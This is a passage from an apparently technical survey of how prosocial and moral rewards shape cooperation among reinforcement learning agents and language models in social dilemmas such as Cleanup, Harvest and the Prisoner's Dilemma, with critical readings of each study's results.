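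In the uniform populations all 30 agents had the same target: 0°, 45° or 90°, with four populations of each kind per game. In the mixed populations the targets came from a bell curve with an average between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. There were 16 of these for each average. The table gives mean collective returns, with standard deviations after the ± sign, and equality scores:

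| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 ± 102 | 0.90 | −10 ± 12 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 ± 52 | 0.97 | 1 ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 ± 248 | 0.29 | 564 ± 235 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 ± 575 | 0.90 | 0 ± 6 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 ± 107 | 0.94 | 2 ± 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 ± 236 | 0.95 | 6 ± 7 | 0.38 |
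| Mixed, average 60° | 861 ± 122 | 0.91 | 319 ± 335 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 ± 233 | 0.76 | 1,939 ± 561 | 0.87 |

The returns seem to be totals over all 30 agents, not over a group of five, because dividing them by 30 gives roughly the per-agent returns reported elsewhere in the paper. They can't be compared with other Cleanup scores.

Uniform altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but their equality score was 0.29, the same as if about nine of the 30 agents shared everything equally and the rest got nothing. McKee and colleagues see this as a variant of the lazy agent problem. When every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents still have to eat them. Most agents settled into supporting the group, whoever they were playing with, and went without apples, while a few specialised in eating.

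To find out how a higher target angle changes behavior, the researchers took one successful mixed population from each game, both with an average target of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also kept further away from other agents, which spreads the harvest over more patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and tended to go to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting until the orchard was bare. The comparison covers only two populations, chosen because they did well, and nearly all of their agents were strongly prosocial.

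### Does the variety itself help?

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations develop better and more general policies than uniform ones. Their main evidence is that mixed populations had a higher median return, a measure that stays low when a few agents take everything. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones (p = 0.020).

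The mixed and uniform populations are hard to compare because they cover different levels of concern. A third of the uniform populations had a target of 90°, where most agents got almost no reward, and none had a target between 45° and 90°. In Cleanup, nearly all of the mixed populations' success came from those averaging 60° and 75°. No uniform population had either target, so there is no uniform result to compare with the mixed populations' 1,939. That result could be due to the variety in concern, or to 75° being a better target than 90°.

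The choice of w also complicates the comparison, because the researchers picked the weight that gave uniform 90° populations the highest collective return and used it for every population. That should have favoured the uniform altruists, which makes it more notable that the 75° populations beat them in Cleanup. Choosing the weight this way doesn't show whether it suited uniform populations at 45°, or would have suited them at 75°.

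Mixed and uniform populations can be compared like for like at 45°. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764 and the uniform ones 666. Based on the published means and standard deviations, a gap that large would occur about one time in seven if variety made no difference. In Cleanup, the mixed populations earned 6 points and the uniform ones 1. This difference is less likely to be chance, but it amounts to about a sixth of an apple per agent, and both kinds of population failed to solve the dilemma.

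Comparing the mixed populations with each other gives better evidence, since some had the same average target but a wider spread. McKee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the median return from the average and the spread. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a somewhat higher median return when the average was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). There was no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30), even though that game had the most striking result for mixed populations.

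Variety might plausibly help because, if all agents have the same extreme target, nothing about them determines who should eat and who should work, whereas in a mixed population those with the lowest targets could eat. But the targets in a mixed population averaging 75° still conflict. A 75° target is met when an agent's co-players earn 3.7 times as much as it does, and a 60° target when they earn 1.7 times as much, so the agents can't all meet their targets. If a group averaging 75° can cope with this conflict when its targets vary, it may also cope when they are all 75°. The missing control, a group with uniform 75° targets, would settle the question.

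### Varied behaviour and varied partners

In a follow-up, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) used a measure of diversity that is not specific to one game. They estimated the probability that two agents drawn from a population choose different actions in the same situation. In HarvestPatch, mixing orientations within populations of four agents made behaviour more diverse than in populations with no orientation (p = 0.00049). Giving all the agents the same orientation did not (p = 0.99).

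The same experiments give some reason to doubt that varied behaviour is useful in this game. Training in a larger population also makes agents behave in more varied ways, and it improved their results in a cooking game and in Capture the Flag, but it had no effect on rewards in HarvestPatch. The HarvestPatch agents had no concern for others, however, so they varied in how they pursued their own apples, not in how much they left for others.

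Variety might also help in another way, by preparing an agent for strangers. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this with a different reward:

training reward = cos(θ) × own reward + sin(θ) × co-players' average reward

This is a weighted sum, and Wei and colleagues note that psychologists usually write orientations this way. The size of the rewards matters in this form. A 0° agent is a plain egoist, and a 90° agent ignores its own rewards.

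The researchers trained four agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on grid versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. For Externality Mushrooms they added a fifth at 90°. Agents with different angles learned clearly different policies, while egoists trained together behaved much alike. Next they froze these agents, trained a new egoist against them, and matched it with unfamiliar players such as tit-for-tat. A score of 1 means the best result of any agent compared in a test, and 0 the worst:

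| Game | New egoist trained with mixed agents | New egoist trained with egoists | Egoist from the original group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

The hoped-for benefit appears only in the Stag Hunt, and it is small. In that game the mixed agents included both cooperators and defectors, so the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken it also learned to adapt, but most of the test players leaned towards defection, which happened to suit the agents trained with egoists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it did not learn to adapt, because the mixed agents either always cooperated or always defected, and the best response to both is to defect. It then met partners who would have rewarded cooperation.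 An egoist needs partners who reciprocate to learn to cooperate, and varying how much agents care about others doesn't supply them.

### Roles that emerge from learned orientations

In all these experiments the designer assigned the angles, but in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) the agents learn them. Each agent has a separate function that decides at every step what share of its reward to pass to each agent, including itself. Every share lies between 0 and 1, but the shares don't have to add up to 1, so one apple can count in full for two agents or hardly at all for any of them. With three agents, the first agent's training reward might be 0.6 of its own reward plus 0.2 of each of the others'.

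Each agent learns these shares from how changes in the others' behaviour affect its own environmental reward, much as the agents in the earlier Escape Room experiment learned their incentive payments.

The shares an agent receives form its role, which its policy takes as an input. The designer also sets k, the maximum rank of the table of shares. With k = 1, every agent's row must be a multiple of the same pattern, so there is in effect one role, while k = 2 lets the rows combine two patterns. A further term ties each role to an agent's long-term behaviour, because otherwise roles could change from moment to moment.

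In a three-player Escape Room, where two agents must hold levers so that the third can leave, the same agent always went to the door while the other two held the levers. Two other methods needed about four times as much experience to succeed, and their agents kept switching roles. In two-player Cleanup, one agent picked apples and shared its reward with the agent that cleaned. In ten-player Cleanup, the average environmental reward was about twice that of the agents that give incentives.

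Li and colleagues also varied k in the ten-player game, which comes closer than most experiments to isolating the effect of differentiation. Values of 2 to 4 worked well. With k = 1 all the agents learned similar orientations and the group did badly, and at k = 9 the roles became erratic. This is decent evidence that some division of labour helps in Cleanup, and that more variety is not always better. But the experiment doesn't hold the average level of concern fixed, since the agents could share more or less at each value of k. The designer also has to guess roughly how many roles a task needs. Fixed roles can also be unfair, since some agents end up with lower environmental rewards than others, as the researchers acknowledge.

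### Caring about some agents and not others

An agent may also care about particular co-players instead of the whole group. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents on a social network and added the full rewards of certain neighbours to each agent's own. They tested three rules for choosing these neighbours. Because the rewards are summed and not averaged, the share of weight an agent places on others grows with the number of chosen neighbours. An agent with four places four fifths of its total weight on others, and an agent with none is an egoist.

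| Neighbours that count | Agents with most concern for others | Agents with least | Outcome in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All direct neighbours | the best connected | the least connected | a best-connected agent did most of the cleaning and earned least |
| Only those in a triangle of mutual links | triangle members | everyone outside | triangles split into cleaners and harvesters, and outsiders free-rode |
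| Only those on a shortest path to the most central agent | everyone else | the most central agent | the central agent harvested, hardly cleaned and earned most |

The patterns were consistent over five random seeds, though different members of a triangle became the cleaner in different runs. Gao and Ventresca describe the patterns as effects of network structure. A simpler reading, which fits all three rows, is that agents who cared a lot about others did the work and agents who cared little or not at all benefited from it. The central agent in the third row benefits from its position only because the rule makes others care about it while it cares about nobody.

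In Harvest, the best-connected agents were usually among those that fined others most and ate the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as sacrificing their own reward to protect the orchard for their neighbours. This policy was hard to learn. In a star-shaped network, where four agents are linked only to a central hub, the hub learned it with only two of five random seeds. With the other three, the hub rarely fined anyone, the outer agents fined each other indiscriminately as they competed for apples, and the group earned less than groups on any other network.

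## Moral rules as rewards, from simple learners to language models

The prosocial rewards described so far all depend on how many points somebody receives. Many moral theories also judge what a person does, regardless of the outcome. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned both kinds of theory into training rewards and had the resulting agents learn by playing against each other and against an egoist.

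### Paying for outcomes or for actions

They defined five moral agents, whose rewards in each round are:

- utilitarian: own points + co-player's points
- rule-following (they call it deontological): −ξ if the agent defects after its co-player cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- equality: 1 − |own points − co-player's points| / (own points + co-player's points)
- kindness: ξ if the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise
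- mixed: β × the equality reward, plus (1 − β) if the agent cooperates

They set ξ to 5, a little above most payoffs in their games, and β to 0.5. The table applies the five formulas to the running Prisoner's Dilemma, for a co-player that cooperated in the previous round:

| Outcome | Points (agent, co-player) | Utilitarian | Rule-following | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
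| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates, co-player defects | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Agent defects, co-player cooperates | 4, 0 | 4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the co-player defected in the previous round, the rule-following column is 0 throughout.

The utilitarian reward is twice the weighted sum at a = 0.5. The equality reward resembles inequity aversion, but it depends only on how equal the players' points are, so mutual defection earns the same reward as mutual cooperation.

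The rule-following and kindness rewards don't depend on the points either player earns. This makes them easy to compute, because the agent doesn't need to know its co-player's score. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions count as cooperating, and in a grid game no action has that label. Neither agent is prosocial in the sense used here, because neither reward rises with anyone's welfare. If the designer swapped the payoffs so that "cooperating" hurt the co-player, the kindness agent would still do it.

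### Who exploited whom

The agents were simple Q-learners that saw what both players did in the previous round. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, with random exploration falling steadily from 100% to zero, and Tennant and colleagues repeated every pairing 100 times. They used three games, including the Volunteer's Dilemma (another name for Chicken) and a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs from the running example.

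| Game | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the egoist learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, rule-following, kindness and mixed agents never defected, so in every run they cooperated with each other and the egoist exploited them.

The reward doesn't fully explain why the rule-following agent steadily cooperates with an egoist. The rule only forbids betraying a cooperator, so once the agent's partner has defected, both actions earn it 0, now and later, as long as it obeys the rule afterwards. Its estimates of the two actions' values start at 0 and stay equal, so its cooperation probably reflects how the program breaks ties.

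The equality agent was the only moral agent that the egoist didn't exploit, because it matched the egoist's defection in every run. Against a copy of itself, it ended in mutual defection in half the runs, and it exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Its reward gives little guidance early on, since cooperating and defecting both earn it 0.7 on average against a partner that chooses at random. Over 10,000 rounds, agents trained for equality therefore produced less of it than agents trained for kindness or total points. With longer training, the equality agent slowly learned to cooperate like the others.

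The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. With these payoffs, it gets a reward of 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting in return, so giving equality half the weight isn't enough to make it defend itself. Defecting in return would give a higher reward only if equality had more than 0.625 of the weight.

Exploitation was less common in the other two games:

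| Game | Egoist exploits one of the four cooperative types | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% of runs | 0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 56–57% | over 40% |
| Stag Hunt | up to 43% | over 55% |

Tennant and colleagues attribute the difference to the payoffs, since the Volunteer's Dilemma has no fear and the Stag Hunt no greed, but that can't be the whole explanation. Against a partner that always cooperates, an egoist earns 1 point more per round by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 1 point more by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. A fully trained egoist would therefore always exploit such a partner in the Volunteer's Dilemma and never in the Stag Hunt, yet the observed figures are not far from an even split in both. Against a partner that acts at random, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 points on average in both games, so the egoist's early experience favoured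 neither action, and it seems to have stopped exploring before it could adjust.

The four cooperative types also gave each other equally good results in all three games, because all their theories recommend cooperation there. Kindness and rule-following agents, for example, earned as many points together as utilitarians did. To distinguish the theories, an experiment would need a game in which the kind act, the permitted act and the act with the highest total points are different.

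### Choosing partners

A moral agent in a fixed pair cannot leave an egoist for another partner. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, all 16 agents saw everyone's latest move, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this time with the running payoffs. Each agent trained one neural network to choose partners and another to play.

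The populations contained nine types of agent. One was the egoist, four were the utilitarian, rule-following, equality and kindness agents, and four were antisocial types with the opposite rewards. For example, one antisocial type tries to minimise the total payoff, and another earns 5 for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

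Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, when utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority. With a rule-following majority, it settled at about 60%, even though the rule-followers themselves cooperated almost all the time. The rate was lower because the rule-followers, when free to choose their partners, mostly picked antisocial agents, which repeatedly defected against them.

This follows from the reward. All agents made a random move 5% of the time, so a rule-follower defected by accident in about 2.5% of its games. Each accident brought a 5-point penalty if the partner had last cooperated, or about 0.125 points per game on average, but no penalty if the partner had last defected. Rule-followers could therefore best avoid the penalty by playing only with partners that had last defected. They ended up with the lowest environmental reward of any type, while often scoring very well on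 their own training reward. Their presence also helped the antisocial agents earn high environmental rewards.

Egoists mostly defected in every population, but they cooperated most where equality agents were the majority, close to 40% of the time. Among utilitarians, their cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. Tennant and colleagues point out that the equality agents also cooperated about 40% of the time. Another reason may be that an equality agent gets the most reward by matching its partner, which makes it behave a little like tit-for-tat, while a utilitarian cooperates with anyone. Still, the equality agents did not reliably behave well, since half of the equality in their population came from mutual defection.

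### Training a language model on moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, the same group (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) later applied these rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model with about two billion parameters. They wrote the value down as a formula, whereas developers usually steer such models with human ratings of their answers, from which any values have to be inferred.

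The training went like this:

1. The model reads a prompt with the payoff table of the running Prisoner's Dilemma. The actions are called "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect), and the prompt never mentions cooperation or the name of the game.
2. The prompt also reports what both players did last time and asks which action would bring the highest score in points.
3. The model answers with one of the two labels. Any other answer earns −6.
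4. After every few games, a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO updates the model.

Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each with five games against a tit-for-tat partner or three against a second model that was also learning. The researchers trained about 5% as many parameters as the model contains and ran each version with five random seeds.

The four rewards compared were the model's own points, the utilitarian total, the rule-following penalty (now −3), and the model's own points combined with that penalty. The combination favors something close to tit-for-tat. If the partner cooperated last time and does so again, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4 − 3 = 1. If the partner defected last time, the penalty doesn't apply, so defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating.

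The model trained on its own points learned to defect. Against tit-for-tat, this is a poor policy even for an egoist, because constant defection earns 1 point per round after the first, while steady cooperation earns 3. Each update probably rewarded an answer only for the points earned in that round, so the partner's later retaliation did not reduce the reward for defecting. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and so earned more environmental reward than the egoistic model. The rule-following model almost never betrayed a cooperator, and it also learned to cooperate in general, though its reward did not require this. The model trained on the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided betraying cooperators.

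In another test, the researchers spent 500 episodes rewarding the model for its own points, then switched to a moral reward. The model defected much less after the switch but still cooperated less than models given moral rewards from the start. In later testing, the two groups behaved alike. Tennant and colleagues describe the model's shift away from defection as unlearning a selfish strategy. Unlearning here means a change in which answers the model tends to give, not a loss of the ability to give the old ones.

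### A value or a label

A model that has learned to increase the total payoff should choose differently when the payoffs change. To test this, Tennant and colleagues had the trained models play five games against a random partner, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". The rule-following model did well, almost never defecting after its partner had cooperated, whatever the game, and mostly defecting after its partner had defected.

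The utilitarian model cooperated nearly always in every game. The last column below gives the average total payoff for each action against the random partner:

| Game | What the utilitarian model did | Average total if it cooperates / defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperated | 5 / 3 |
| Stag Hunt | cooperated | 5.5 / 2.5 |
| Chicken | cooperated | 4.5 / 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | cooperated | 2.5 / 2.5 |
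| Defective Coordination | cooperated | 1 / 4 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In Defective Coordination, both players gain most when both choose the action labelled "defect". Defective Coordination is the only one of the five games in which a utilitarian facing this partner should clearly stop cooperating, but the model kept cooperating. The researchers suggest that training only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation gives the highest total payoff, biased the model towards cooperation itself.

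Further checks in their appendix support this. When they kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, making "action2" mean cooperating, the egoistic model kept choosing "action2" and looked highly moral, while the models with moral rewards looked worse. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the egoistic models again seemed more cooperative than the moral ones, because they kept picking the action in the same position.

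There is some evidence that the models learned a broader lesson too. They behaved much as before when the prompt gave the payoffs in ordinary sentences instead of a table. When the prompt told a story about cleaning a shared flat, with no payoffs, their choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training. The test with new action labels is weaker evidence than it seems, since "action3" comes before "action4" just as "action1" comes before "action2". The researchers acknowledge that a model may simply have learned to pick the lower number.

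The training changed behaviour reliably, but most of what the model learned seems tied to the form of the question. The rule carried over to other games better than concern for the total did. This difference may reflect the rule more than the model, because following the rule requires only checking the partner's last move, while a utilitarian has to work out the consequences each time.

More varied training might help. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a language model for responding to written moral dilemmas according to a chosen theory. Its answers shifted towards utilitarian or rule-based ethics even on kinds of cases it had not been trained on, though training for virtue ethics remained difficult. This is a broader test than one payoff table, but the model is rewarded for agreeing with a theory. It may give the approved answer to a dilemma and still act differently in a game.

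### Learning from worked examples

Language models can also learn preferences from written examples, without rewards. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, to imitate written solutions to games. They used a formula to work out the best move in each game and wrote up the reasoning. They prepared 400 examples for a self-interested decision-maker and 400 for a moral one.

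Their moral decision-maker maximises

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player followed the same strategy

with κ = 0.5. The co-player's payoff doesn't appear. As in Kant-Q, the agent asks what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, acting alike gives 3 points for cooperation and 1 for defection, while defecting earns 1 point more against any given partner, so the agent cooperates when κ is above 1/3.

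All the examples came from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Before training, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of these games, compared with 30% for human subjects, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Prompting it to be self-interested or moral didn't produce consistent play. After training, the self-interested version never cooperated as second mover, while the moral version cooperated 89% of the time when the first mover had cooperated.

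One result suggests that the moral version had learned part of the reasoning. It always returned cooperation in five of the six games, but only 32% of the time in the sixth. In that game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while exploitation gave one player 90 and the other 10. A player equally likely to be in either role would average 50 that way, so a rule for everybody would favour exploitation.

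The self-interested version made mistakes that an egoist shouldn't make:

- As first mover it always cooperated. In that sixth game, given what it said it expected from its partner, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training set contained too many cases in which opening with cooperation was correct.
- In a bargaining game, it could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. It rejected the offer in all 50 sessions, whereas the original GPT-4o accepted about half the time.

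The moral version also departed from its formula outside the training game. In a simulated market with two sellers, it set the lowest prices of the three models, and when the prompt stressed competition, its prices fell below the competitive level. But two sellers earn more when both charge high prices than when both charge low ones, so asking "what if we both did this?" should push prices up. The model may have drawn on a general association between morality and fair prices, learned in its original training. Customers would benefit, but the low prices can't be credited to the preference that the researchers meant to instil.

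### When moral conduct costs points

The last comparison involves no training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called MORALSIM, which places existing language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game with a story in which defecting is wrong. In one story, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival firms can train a product on data that violates users' privacy, and in the third, they can save money with a harmful cleaning product. A neutral version of each game has no such story. The partner either always cooperates or always defects, and in some runs the game ends early for a model that earns too little.

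The models read the payoffs in the prompt but do not learn from them, and the prompts set no explicit goal. The points are therefore an environmental reward without being a training reward. The share of moral choices, which in the public goods game is the share of its money that a model contributes, varied widely among the nine models, including these five:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral story |
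|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 8% |

A moral story raised the share for every model, but none behaved morally throughout. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is little evidence about current ones. Backmann and colleagues also report that moral conduct lowered the models' payoffs, sometimes severely. Their payoff measure makes this nearly inevitable, because it compares each choice with the best response to the partner's move in that round, which is always to defect. Because the partners never respond to the model's choices, the experiment leaves out the main way cooperation can raise a player's payoff.

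GPT-4o's score of 20% in the neutral version is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Lu and colleagues, where it opened with cooperation 97% of the time before training. The settings differ, since half of MORALSIM's partners always defect and one of its games is a public goods game, but a model that matched its partner exactly would still have scored 50%. Researchers could therefore have described the same model as strongly cooperative or mostly selfish, depending on which game they used.

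## Concern for others that is evolved, learned or based on empathy

In most experiments with prosocial agents, the designer decides how much the agents care about each other, and the simulation shows each agent its co-players' rewards. Both are hard to arrange outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object that a reward is an agent's private signal of how good an experience was. People can't observe this signal in each other, and rival makers of self-driving cars have no reason to reveal what they train their cars to maximise. If agents cooperate because they can see each other's rewards, their success doesn't show whether they could cooperate without that information.

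Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, raised the same objection and compared the two kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest. Some agents had a social value orientation and saw everyone's rewards. Others saw only the part of the map around them and earned extra reward for curiosity or for influencing others' actions. The agents that saw everyone's rewards did better in Cleanup, but the two kinds differed little in Harvest. However, nothing rewarded the curious or influential agents for helping anyone, so their weaker results in Cleanup don't show that agents need to see others' rewards. The experiment also illustrates the trouble with setting concern by hand, since the best average target angle for groups with varied orientations was 75° in Cleanup but only 15° in Harvest.

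### Evolving the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, used a simulated version of natural selection to set the agents' concern for others. Their agents still see everyone's rewards. Each agent's training reward is:

own environmental reward + v₁·h₁ + v₂·h₂

The last two terms come from the reward network, a neural network with two units, h₁ and h₂. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the five players' recent rewards, using its own weights, and adds a constant. If the result is negative, the unit outputs zero. The contribution of each past reward shrinks by 2.5% per step. Depending on its weights, the network can reward an agent when others do well or penalise it for a gap between its rewards and theirs, much as inequity aversion does.

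Agents learn quickly, while their reward networks evolve more slowly through selection. In each episode, five agents from a population of 50 play for 1,000 steps, and each adjusts its policy to earn more training reward while its reward network stays fixed. From time to time, the program replaces less successful reward networks with copies of more successful ones and slightly changes some of their weights at random. It measures success by environmental return averaged over many episodes, so a network can't succeed merely by giving its agent a large training reward.

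When each agent has its own reward network, co-players meet at random, and selection depends on each agent's own environmental return, selection favors defection in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. Defectors always earn 1 point more than cooperators, so the networks that produce defectors keep spreading, even as everyone's earnings fall. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the grid games. With random groups, individual reward networks did not improve results in Cleanup, where agents without them earned a total of about zero, and improved them only moderately in Harvest.

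One remedy is to rank agents by how cooperative they have recently been and let those with similar ranks play each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators would then earn 3 points and defectors 1, so selection would favour cooperation. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it depended on how far the agent's return fell below the average, which would also make an incompetent harvester look cooperative. Agents with reward networks earned high returns when grouped this way. Grouping did not help agents without reward networks, presumably because they learn only from their own points, whoever they play with.

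The other remedy is to evolve policies and reward networks separately. For each episode, the program draws five policies at random and gives them all the same reward network. It then selects policies by their individual returns but reward networks by the group's total. A network's score doesn't improve when one player exploits another, because both players use that network. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a network scores 6 if it leads both players to cooperate and 2 if it leads both to defect. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents that shared a reward network did as well as both the grouped agents and agents with hand-tuned inequity aversion.

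The two games produced different networks. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed a reason to stop others from taking too much. A version of the network that used players' expected future returns instead of their past rewards did worse, probably because those expectations are unreliable until the agents have learned to predict well.

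Selection on individual success alone did not produce concern for the group. In the version with a shared network, the experimenters measured success by the group's total, and evolution produced a reward that increased it. They no longer had to guess the right weights for each game, but they still decided whose welfare mattered. Agents with a shared network also never met co-players with a different one, so they evolved without any test of whether their concern for others would persist among egoists.

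### Giving to co-players that help

Kong and colleagues designed an agent called LASE that protects itself against exploiters by changing how much it gives to each co-player. It sees its surroundings, its own reward and everyone's actions, but not other agents' rewards. At each step it does the following:

1. It estimates its own future return, given what it sees and what every player has just done.
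2. For each co-player, it generates a guess at what that co-player can see, and uses the guess to predict how likely the co-player was to take each possible action.
3. It works out the return it would expect on average across those actions, with everyone else's actions unchanged.
4. It subtracts this average from its estimate for what the co-player actually did. It divides the result by the difference between its estimates for the co-player's best and worst possible actions, then by the number of co-players.
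5. If the result is positive, it gives the co-player that share of its reward. Otherwise it gives nothing.

Suppose a LASE agent has three co-players in Cleanup. It expects a return of 10 if one of them cleans and 6 if that co-player does anything else. If it thought the co-player had a 25% chance of cleaning, its average expected return was 7. When the co-player cleans, the agent gives it (10 − 7)/(10 − 6)/3, or a quarter, of its own reward. If the agent had thought the chance was 90%, it would give only about 3%.

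The rule therefore rewards help that exceeds expectations. Kong and colleagues compare this to the particular pleasure people feel when someone who seemed unkind helps them. Oddly, the rule gives nothing to a co-player whose help is completely predictable.

A LASE agent's training reward is the part of its own reward that it keeps plus the gifts it receives. Two LASE agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while ordinary egoistic learners ended up defecting. LASE groups also came close to the maximum total reward in grid versions of the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In the Coin Game and Cleanup, they avoided the worst outcomes but earned less than agents trained on the group's total reward.

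In Cleanup, LASE agents gave away about 35% of their rewards. A simpler version, which treated all co-player actions as equally likely, gave away 46% and performed only slightly worse. Predicting co-players' actions therefore seems to reduce giving more than it enables cooperation.

In the Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues plot, one of the four agents did all the cleaning and earned no points from the game, but it received the most gifts. They report an equality score of 0.802 for LASE. When one agent in four earns no points, the equality score for points alone can't exceed 0.75, so the reported score apparently includes gifts.

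To test how LASE deals with exploiters, the researchers placed one trained agent with three players that followed fixed rules: one always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave more to the cleaner than to the player that only collected apples. In a second test, it played with three egoists that were still learning. Its gifts led one of them to clean, so the LASE agent could collect apples. An agent trained on the group's total reward raised the group's return by a similar amount, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

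The method that Kong and colleagues describe as a model of empathy looks more like reciprocity. The size of a gift depends on what the co-player has done for the agent, not on what the co-player needs. A starving co-player that can't affect the agent's return would get nothing. The method also requires rewards that agents can transfer to each other, and recipients can't refuse a gift.

### Coupled internal states

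*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) bases helping on need. Its agents earn reward for keeping an internal state, such as energy, close to a target. A number called the drive measures how far the state is from that target, and the reward at each step is proportional to how much the drive has fallen.

The simplest of their experiments is based on a study of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat or pass some to the other, the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps. The Possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low.

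The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs each. In two of them, half the Partner's drive counted towards the Possessor's:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | no | no | hardly ever passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | hardly ever passed food |
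| Affective empathy | no | yes | passed food often, whether needed or not |
| Full empathy | yes | yes | passed food mainly when the Partner's energy was low |

Seeing the Partner's need did not by itself lead the Possessor to help, but it made helping more efficient once that need affected the Possessor's reward. The same pattern appeared in two games with movement. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could become too weak to move until the other brought it food.

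In the corridor game, an agent's drive is the square of its energy's distance from the target, and a meal raises energy by 0.1. A coupled Possessor whose energy is 0.1 below the target lowers its own drive by 0.01 if it eats the meal. If it gives the meal to a Partner 0.5 below the target, the Partner's drive falls by 0.09, and the Possessor counts half of that, or 0.045. The Possessor therefore gains more by giving the meal away, though it would gain more by eating if both were equally hungry.

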